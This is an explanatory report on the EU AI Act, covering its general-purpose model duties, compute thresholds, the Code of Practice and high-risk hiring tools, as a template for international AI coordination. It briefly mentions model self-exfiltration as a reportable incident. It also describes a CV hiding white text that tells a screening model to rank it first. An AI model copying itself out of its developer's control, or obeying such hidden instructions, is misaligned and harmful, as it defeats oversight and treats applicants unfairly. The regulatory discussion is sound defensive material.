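# The EU AI Act and Global AI Risk Initiatives as Models for International Coordination

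## Why countries might coordinate on AI, and the terms of the debate

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is a 2024 law that binds companies selling AI in Europe, wherever they are based. Global AI risk initiatives are a looser group of projects that includes draft treaties, plans for new international bodies, and declarations by heads of government. Most of them focus on the gravest dangers from the most capable systems. People who want states to coordinate on AI tend to take either the Act or these initiatives as their model. The practical question is whether states can agree on safety rules that their rivals will follow, without giving up more progress than they are willing to lose.

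National leaders differ on how to govern AI. At the November 2026 summit of APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies, President Donald Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" of AI, though he also spoke of "bad elements" that need careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). President Xi Jinping of China called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Eleven days later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged all nations to support the principle of human control, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

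### Why one country's rules may fall short

The case for international rules starts from harms that cross borders. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) singles out two: weaponization, in which someone uses AI to do mass harm, for instance by engineering a new pathogen, and loss of control, in which operators can no longer stop an autonomous system from pursuing its goals. A government could supervise every laboratory within its borders and still leave its citizens exposed to a pandemic that began with a model trained abroad.

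This reasoning does not apply to most AI harms. Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that states can manage many AI issues locally or nationally, and their chart of risks places a failed medical diagnosis or one person's lost job far from uncontrolled superintelligence. The argument for a global agreement therefore depends on a few extreme outcomes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed agreements, acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely or how near those outcomes are. Cass-Beggs and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was a small possibility that systems posing such risks would arrive within a few years. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) that a United Nations scientific panel has since found that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months,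 while reliable methods of control lag behind.

Trade makes the problem harder because companies offer the same model to customers all over the world, so a flaw that one country's regulator lets through also reaches users elsewhere. Very few countries can build frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. Two governments could therefore cover most of the relevant hardware, but any limit that the United States refused would not cover three quarters of it. The EU shares the remaining tenth with every other country, which suggests that its leverage comes more from its customers than from its AI laboratories.

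States also have reason to avoid acting first. A state that slows its own developers for safety gives rivals time to gain ground, and it may lose sales or military strength without making the world much safer. Every government can reason this way even if all would prefer that everyone slow down. Game theorists study this problem with formal models.

### What an AI race is

An AI race is competition in which each company or state speeds up or cuts safety work because it fears that rivals will get ahead. Two firms that release better products every year are in ordinary competition unless at least one of them would have taken more care without the other. Racing is hard to observe because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer is moving quickly out of fear or enthusiasm.

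Companies compete for customers, investment and staff, and a developer might shorten its testing to launch before a competitor. A regulator can reduce this pressure by holding every firm in the market to the same rule, so that firms that obey it are not at a disadvantage. States compete for military and economic power, and no authority above them can impose a common rule. Governments therefore have to consent to a limit, and they will want some form of verification, meaning a way to check that the other parties are complying.

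Competition among AI companies feeds competition among states. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that after the Shenzhen talks US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American AI labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres. Yet Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This suggests that rivals can agree on something while they compete, but Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, so it is weak evidence that either side would accept a limit that weakened its competitive position.

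### Instruments that people often confuse

Calls for "global rules" can mean several different things. One is a regional law with effect abroad, such as the AI Act. A legislature passes it, regulators and courts enforce it, and it applies to foreign firms that want to sell in the region. No foreign government has to consent. However, the law cannot bind another state, and a company can avoid it by staying out of the market. Such rules may still spread further when firms apply them worldwide or other states copy them, which scholars call the Brussels effect.

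A treaty is a written agreement between states that, under international law, binds only the states that consent to it. Its duties fall on governments, which usually need domestic laws to pass them on to companies. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, began work in spring 2022 on what GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) describes as the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council is a regional body, but states outside it can choose to join its conventions. The AI Act, by contrast, applies to American and Chinese firms whether or not their governments agree to it.

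That treaty is called a framework convention. It sets aims and institutions first, and supplementary agreements called protocols later add specific binding duties. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) defines framework conventions by this two-step process and contrasts them with separate treaties that each govern one isolated issue without developing into a regime. States can sign a framework convention before they have settled the difficult issues, but they may never settle them. For AI, the paper favours a hybrid, a convention of wide scope that already contains specific obligations on the issues where states agree.

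Other instruments are not directly binding. A technical standard specifies in detail how to build or test something, and companies are free to ignore it. But standards carry legal weight in Europe, because if a provider follows an official European standard for high-risk AI, its system is presumed to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of answers about the Act, calls standards voluntary "but decisive for legal certainty". When the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed an August 2025 deadline, the Commission proposed postponing the legal duties, and the EU has since delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months.

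A voluntary commitment is a public promise that is neither required by law nor enforceable in court. Those who make one keep it to protect their reputation or to avoid stricter rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes one such scheme, the AI Pact, which invites companies to comply with key duties of the Act. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing regime. APEC also operates through voluntary commitments and consensus.

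A scientific panel supplies evidence and leaves the rules to others. The co-chairs of the UN's 40-member panel made no policy recommendations in their first report, in July 2026, because they thought these would politicise its work. Consensus among the UN's many member governments takes time. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* relays a proposal from the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford AI Governance Initiative to let the UN build broad agreement slowly while another body reports on extreme risks more often.

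### The AI Act in outline

The Commission published its draft in April 2021. Negotiators then disagreed on matters from the law's scope to its enforcement, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the text. The European Parliament approved the compromise on 13 March 2024, and the Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 21 May (European Sources Online). Both institutions agreed on amendments in June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026).

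The Act grades duties by risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. Chatbots and deepfakes fall under transparency rules, and most other systems face no new obligations. The duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and to a lesser extent on the deployer, which uses it in its own work. In the Commission's example, the provider is the firm that makes a CV-screening tool and the deployer is the bank that screens applicants with it. The grading depends on a system's intended purpose, but a general-purpose AI model has no single purpose because it can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products. The Act therefore sets separate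 rules for these models. Their providers must document them, and providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risk, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with mass-casualty attacks or escape from human control.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act sets the law's reach and its limits. The Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. It also covers foreign providers and deployers that sell no AI systems in Europe if people there use their system's output. For example, it would cover a recruiter in Singapore that uses AI software to rank candidates for an employer in Berlin.

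The Act's exclusions matter just as much for coordination between rivals. The Act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by a public body or a private firm. The preamble's reason is that public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for military AI, as quoted on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* page. Europe's legislators thus left the military side of any race between states to treaties. However, the limits of the exclusion are unclear. *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that it contravenes earlier EU case law, which a future ruling could reassert, and that officials will struggle to distinguish national security from ordinary public security.

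Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act therefore generally starts to apply when a product goes on sale, although much of the competition between developers may happen earlier, while they train the model.

### What counts as a global AI risk initiative

The Global AI Risks Initiative is a project of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a research institute in Waterloo, Canada. Its director, Duncan Cass-Beggs, was previously head of strategic foresight at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, according to a contributor's biography from SCAI (2025). The initiative published the 2024 paper by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, which proposes a framework convention with a first protocol on public safety and security. It is a modest operation. Open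 Philanthropy's *Centre for International Governance Innovation Global AI Risks Initiative* page lists a recommended grant of $300,000. The initiative has no authority over any government, but it does have access to officials. It ran a workshop with Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, on five scenarios for AI and national security up to 2030, according to the AI Governance Tracker's *CIGI publishes AI and National Security Scenarios Workshop Summary Report*.

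In lower case, "global AI risk initiatives" covers many more efforts. The similarly named Harnessing AI Risk Initiative campaigns for an open assembly of states to found a new global democratic organisation by treaty. The Future Society, the nonprofit that runs the *International AI Governance* programme, works mainly with middle powers, helping them adopt strict rules for powerful systems. Governments also have their own initiatives. All 193 UN member states had a seat at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and later that month 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

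Some specialists doubt that these efforts should converge. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls moves to consolidate international AI governance "premature and ill-suited" to a technology that changes so fast, and favours the present decentralised mix because it can adapt. Someone who opposes a single centre for this reason could still want the United States and China to agree on specific limits.

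### Two tests for any measure

The first test of a law, treaty or pledge is whether it restrains racing, meaning that it leads companies or states to take more care, or to hold back at dangerous points, when they otherwise would not. The second is how much it hinders useful development by delaying or preventing treatments and products, adding compliance costs, or causing small firms to give up. A declaration that imposes no duties hinders development very little, but it may restrain nobody. A demanding regional law could hinder development considerably and still not change the race between states.

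Policymakers disagree about whether regulation slows AI or helps it spread. Trump complains that regulation stifles AI. The Commission maintains that distrust and legal uncertainty slow its uptake, and that divergent national rules would fragment the European market, so a common law could help it spread. Poorer countries may also worry less about slower progress at the frontier than about never getting access to frontier AI. In the written consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others ranked safety first.

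Different kinds of evidence bear on the two tests. Legal texts show whom a measure binds and what it leaves out, and therefore the most racing it could restrain. Enforcement records show whether regulators act on those texts, and diplomatic records show whether the states that matter sign up. Formal models and simulations can isolate a rule's effect on incentives, but only under their own assumptions. Treaty history shows what rivals have accepted for other dangerous technologies, and technical studies show whether inspectors could detect cheating on AI in particular. The main evidence on the cost of rules is economic, such as data on compliance spending, investment and delayed launches. Comparative law bears on both tests, because a rule that other countries copy covers more of the competitors and can spare firms the expense of following different rules in every market.

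## What the EU AI Act requires of general-purpose models

Articles 51 to 56 of the AI Act set the rules for general-purpose models. They bear more directly on an AI race than any other part of the Act because they apply to the companies that build frontier models. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market at that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules in August 2026.

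The Act defines a general-purpose model without a numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add one. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the compute used to train a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. The threshold is only indicative, and a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the rules even if its training took ten times as much compute. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

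### What every provider owes

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for every provider. The provider must keep technical documentation that covers how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must tell firms that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

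Model providers must inform the firms that build on their models because those firms have duties of their own. A company that builds a CV-screening tool on someone else's model is the provider of a high-risk system, and it cannot meet its obligations without knowing where that model tends to fail. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information model providers must supply, starting with a general description of the model. A firm that believes a model provider has broken the rules can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), so the AI Office does not have to rely entirely on what model providers report about themselves.

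European copyright law lets rights holders opt their works out of text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis on which AI training depends. A provider's copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect those opt-outs. The training summary is the only one of these four items that Article 53 requires providers to publish.

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a model there. The representative keeps the technical documentation available for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why, according to the text of Article 54 in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

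Providers of open-source models have fewer duties. They do not need to keep the technical documentation, supply information to firms that build on the model, or appoint a representative. The rationale is that anyone can already inspect an open model. To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information about its use, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission rejects licences that forbid commercial use or that require companies to negotiate separate terms once they pass a certain number of users. Providers also lose the exemption if they charge for access, but not if they sell optional support.

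Open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because published parameters reveal little about the data used to train the model. The open-source exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. This matters for safety because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its parameters.

Under the guidelines, a firm that adapts another company's model becomes a provider of a general-purpose model only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few adaptations were that large.

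### How a model comes to count as a systemic risk

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, and impossible to measure before a model exists, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in total has such capabilities unless its provider can show otherwise.

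For many language models, a provider can estimate the total with a simple approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. For two models that each train on 15 trillion tokens, the results are:

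- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- 405 billion parameters: 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The smaller model is below the threshold, and the larger one is at more than three times the threshold. A model trained on this amount of text would reach the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, which would not change the result for either model.

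If a provider trains a model on synthetic data that it keeps private, it must also count the compute used to generate that data, including discarded samples, toward the total. Suppose the provider of the 70-billion-parameter model had first used the larger model to write ten trillion tokens of private training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this would add 8.1 × 10²⁴ operations and bring the total to about 1.4 × 10²⁵, above the threshold.

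However, the provider would not have to count the compute used to train the larger model, even if the smaller one learned by imitating it, a technique called distillation. This leaves a gap, because a distilled model can acquire much of a larger model's ability while its own compute total stays low. Providers may also leave out compute spent on safety evaluations, so they have no reason to cut testing to stay under the threshold.

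A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that its model will pass it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run begins. The notification can therefore arrive while the model is still in training. The provider must also manage systemic risk throughout the model's lifecycle, which the Commission considers to include the main training run. These rules therefore apply before a product is sold, but only to models intended for the European market.

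The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It has to prove this, for example with benchmark scores, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not exempt a model because its provider has added good safeguards, since it considers that such a model still poses the risk and that the provider must keep managing it. Evidence that the model is not among the most advanced would be a better argument.

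The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include compute, the number of parameters, and the size and quality of the training data. This power could close the gap for distilled models if the Commission notices them. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

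Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, in April 2026, tens of models were about to pass the threshold and the Commission had not committed to changing it.

### The added duties

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the four further duties of a provider whose model poses systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that could arise from the model's development, release or use. It must report serious incidents without undue delay. And it must secure both the model and the hardware that holds it.

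The duty to assess and mitigate covers risks "at Union level", so it does not extend to harm that stays outside Europe. This makes little difference for the most extreme risks, since they cross borders. It would matter more for a harm such as a wave of AI-assisted fraud confined to Brazil. States that copied the article into a treaty would need to change the wording.

The AI Office interprets "serious incident" to include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters or "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of its developer's systems. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Code of Practice gives a provider two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. The longest deadline is 15 days.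 A provider that does not yet know everything must still report on time and note what is missing.

### One model's path through the Code of Practice

Article 55 does not list the dangers that a provider must test for or set a limit on acceptable risk. Most large Western providers rely on the Code of Practice for the details. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers, and the Safety and Security chapter is for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

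Suppose the provider of the 405-billion-parameter model has signed the whole Code. It first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will assess and manage risk, and sends it to the AI Office. The framework has to name the people responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold them need enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work. The Commission also expects a "healthy risk culture", which an outsider would find much harder to check.

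The provider then identifies the risks its model might pose. The chapter requires it to consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others. For each risk, the provider writes scenarios, such as one in which a person with little training in biology uses the model to produce a dangerous pathogen.

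The provider then analyses each risk by collecting outside evidence, testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. In the pathogen scenario, it might compare how far novices get on a relevant task with and without the model's help. Qualified outside evaluators should normally test the model too, but the Code exempts providers that have searched for evaluators and found none, and providers whose model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough.

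The provider now has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It has already defined tiers of risk in its framework, mainly by what a model can do, and explained which tiers it will accept and why. It must leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities that users later discover. If the pathogen risk is too high, the provider might add filters that block dangerous biological questions, hire people to try to get around them, and repeat the analysis. It may go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable by its own criteria. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or take some other suitable measure.

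The provider sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining its decision, but does not need the office's approval before release. After release, it keeps monitoring the model and must revise its assessment if the grounds for its decision change.

### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code (Kroet, 2025). The Commission's list now has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Most of the others are smaller firms that are unlikely to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how much of the frontier the Code covers.

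Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In a July 2025 post on X, the company supported that chapter but called the copyright part an overreach and said other requirements were harmful to innovation. It must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe is on the wrong path, according to Kroet. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, also complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. Meta has signed a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content, according to the European Commission. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories to the general-purpose code. Every company that offers general-purpose models in the EU must obey Articles 53 to 55 whether or not it signs, but companies that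 refuse must prove their compliance in another way.

The Commission gives companies some reasons to sign the Code. It will mainly check whether signatories keep to the Code, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets fines. Providers that don't sign have to explain their own approach, for instance by comparing it with the Code point by point, and can expect more requests for information. Christoph (2026) argues in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that more providers will have a tangible reason to sign if the AI Office makes this difference visible. But the Code is a temporary tool until official European standards are ready, and only those will carry a legal presumption of compliance. A signatory can also withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

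The Commission can approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a kind of secondary legislation, which would give the code general validity across the EU. Providers would then gain less by not signing it.

### The rules as a template for other agreements

A government that copied these articles would get a procedure for managing risk but no agreed limit on risk. Under the Code, the provider decides how much risk is acceptable and justifies its choice. The Act also does not cap capability, so a developer may release even the most powerful model yet built if it can show that it has assessed the systemic risks and reduced them adequately.

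There are good reasons for leaving this much to providers. They know their own models better than any regulator does, and nobody yet has a reliable way to convert a test score into the probability of a catastrophe. The European Commission warned in 2025 that the market for outside evaluators was still developing and that their methods might be inconsistent. A legislature that fixed an acceptable level of risk in 2024 would have had to guess, and the argument over the 10²⁵ threshold shows how quickly a number can become outdated. Article 55 instead requires methods that reflect the state of the art, so providers have to improve their testing as the science improves.

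Flexibility probably helped to win support too. Several direct competitors signed the safety chapter, and xAI accepted it while rejecting the other two. But signing may have been easy because it required little that companies were not already doing. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code. Such a close fit keeps costs low but makes it hard to tell whether the Code has changed what a company does.

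The main objection is that the company that judges the risk also loses money if it delays, so competition is likely to distort its judgement. A provider that sees a rival launch first could rewrite its framework to accept a higher tier of risk. It would have to explain the change to the AI Office but would not need permission. Two providers with equally dangerous models could reach opposite decisions while both following the Code, and the more permissive one would get to market sooner. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by setting the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure themselves, although they have decades of accident data to base it on.

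The Commission can question a provider's criteria and order it to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. This supervision is a check on lenient self-assessment. But without an agreed level of acceptable risk, officials would have to argue each case separately against a company that knows far more about the model, and the model might be in use while they argued.

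The Act does not cap model capability, and opinion is divided on whether it should. A cap would be the most direct way to restrain a race, and it would not depend on each developer's judgement. But it would block useful applications as well as dangerous ones, and a cap that applied only in Europe would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. The second objection is hard to answer for a regional law, but it has less force against a treaty that all the leading states had joined.

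The definition of systemic risk is also hard to use to hold developers back, because its standard moves. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those of the most advanced models at the time, which the Commission does not regard as a fixed level, so the standard rises as the frontier advances. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen would be no safer in two years, but its provider could argue by then that it was no longer among the most advanced. The fixed compute threshold makes that argument harder for large models, since the provider would still have to rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities. States that feared a particular ability would do better to define that ability directly.

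The Act's most drastic measure, an order to take a model off the EU market, would still let the developer continue to train the model and sell it everywhere else. Other governments could adopt the Act's early notification and incident reports without deciding how much risk they would tolerate, and they would learn more about what their rivals were building. To make any developer stop, they would have to agree on the level of risk or capability at which every developer must stop.

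## What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on what people use AI for, unlike the duties on general-purpose models, which depend on what a model can do. The high-risk rules apply to AI systems, the finished products that firms build on models. The same model can therefore be subject to the rules when it helps to decide an asylum claim but not when it suggests recipes. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the start of the rules to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

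### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces as amended, sets out both routes. One covers products that the EU already regulates for safety under laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to check the product before sale (a third-party conformity assessment). Because both conditions must hold, only some of the AI in regulated products is high-risk, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) point out.

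The Omnibus narrowed this route by tightening the definition of a safety component. Software that stops a surgical robot's arm when the patient moves still qualifies, but software that just makes the robot's schedule more efficient qualifies only if its failure would endanger someone.

The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics, such as remote face recognition, where the law permits it
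- critical infrastructure, such as safety controls for electricity supply or road traffic
- education, including admissions, marking and watching for cheating in exams
- employment, including filtering job applications and deciding on promotion or dismissal
- essential services, including benefit claims, credit scores, life and health insurance, and emergency calls
- law enforcement, such as judging the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will reoffend
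- migration and border control, such as examining asylum and visa applications
- justice and elections, such as helping judges to interpret the law or trying to sway voters

The Commission can add a use to the list only if it falls within these eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already there. An AI agent that trades shares falls outside all eight, so the EU would have to pass a new law to include it.

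### The exception for minor tasks

A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it has no real influence on the decision, and it does at least one of four kinds of task. It may perform a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a common format. It may improve work a person has finished, such as the wording of a letter. It may detect departures from past decisions, such as a mark that is unusual for a particular teacher, as long as it does not replace the teacher's judgement without proper human review. Or it may do preparatory work, such as translating an applicant's documents.

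The exception never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, health or behaviour. For other systems, the provider decides whether the exception applies. The provider must document its reasoning before it sells the system, show it to the authorities if they ask, and register the system in a public EU database. The Omnibus kept this registration requirement but shortened the form.

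Providers have had little official help with these judgements. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but the Commission still described them as drafts in September.

### Building a tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a small software firm in Lisbon builds a tool that ranks job applicants and sells it to a supermarket chain in Poland. The firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The tool is high-risk because evaluating candidates is a listed use and ranking them by likely performance is profiling. Osborne Clarke's comparison of the original and amended Act sets out what the firm must do.

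The firm's first task is risk management, which continues for as long as the tool is in use. The firm lists the harms it can foresee from normal use and from likely misuse. For example, the tool might mark down women because most past hires were men, or a manager might use the scores to set pay. The firm should remove such risks through design where it can, then add controls, and then give buyers information and, where appropriate, training.

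The firm must also test the tool against measures and thresholds that it has set in advance. The tool might, for example, shortlist 60% of the qualified men in a test set and 45% of the qualified women. The Act does not specify whether a gap of 15 percentage points is acceptable. It requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", and the firm makes that judgement, much as the provider of a frontier model does under the Code of Practice.

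The data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also suit the place where customers will use the tool, so a firm that trained only on Portuguese applications would have to adapt its data before selling in Poland. To look for bias, the firm may need data on applicants' ethnicity or health, which data-protection law normally bars it from using. The Act allows the firm to use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and requires it to delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

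Before the sale, the firm must write technical documentation that shows how the tool meets each requirement, though small companies can use a simplified form. The firm must keep this documentation for ten years. The tool must record events automatically so that someone can later reconstruct how it reached a ranking or notice that it has begun to malfunction. The firm must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

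The instructions for use given to the supermarket chain must state what the tool is for, how accurate it is and when it is likely to fail. Where appropriate, they must also state how well it works for particular groups of people.

The Act requires human oversight, which depends partly on how a system is designed. For example, a recruiter using a hiring tool must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, overrule its rankings and stop it. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

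The tool must also be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level, for which the Act gives no figures. Security includes resistance to inputs designed to mislead the model. For example, the firm should expect that an applicant could hide a line of white text in a CV that instructs the model to rank that CV first.

The Act requires the firm to have a quality management system that covers these duties. The system sets out written policies and procedures for design, testing, data and incident reports, and states who is responsible for each. The firm can scale the system to its size, as long as it stays rigorous enough to comply with the Act.

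### Who checks the tool

For most listed uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Under this procedure, called internal control, it checks its own quality system and documentation without any outsider taking part. Other high-risk systems may need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for this work.

| Kind of system | Example | Who assesses it before sale | Duties start |
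|---|---|---|---|
| Listed use other than biometrics | Tool that ranks job applicants | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics | Remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated product or its safety component | Safety software in a surgical robot | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

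The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses. It would have to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies.

Once the Lisbon firm is satisfied that its tool meets the requirements, it signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for that claim. It then adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles, and registers itself and the tool in the EU database. A firm from outside the EU would also need a representative there, and any importer would have to confirm that the assessment had taken place.

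After the sale, the firm must monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents. If it finds that the tool breaks the rules, the firm must immediately fix, disable or withdraw it. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a system that keeps learning can change without one in ways that its provider planned and documented at the start.

The first outside check may therefore come only after the tool has started ranking people. National market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and logs, but the Act does not require them to inspect the tool before it goes on sale. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office takes over this role for most systems whose provider also made the underlying model. If OpenAI sold its own applicant-ranking tool, the AI Office would supervise it. A national authority would supervise the Lisbon firm, even if the firm had built its tool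 on the same OpenAI model.

### What the employer must do

The supermarket chain has fewer duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists in full. It must follow the tool's instructions and assign oversight to someone with the competence, training and authority to overrule the tool. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and representative. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it suspects that the tool endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the tool.

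The chain must also tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. If it used a similar tool on its staff, for example to decide promotions, it would have to inform the affected workers and their representatives beforehand.

Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score borrowers or price life and health insurance must carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must send the results to the market surveillance authority. Ordinary private employers are exempt. A city council would have to assess the Lisbon firm's tool before using it to hire clerks, but the supermarket chain would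 not, although a rejected applicant may lose as much in either case.

A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. If the chain set up a general chatbot to rank applicants, it would change the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one and take over all the provider's duties. The chatbot's maker would then have to give the chain documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

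### Technical standards and why they ran late

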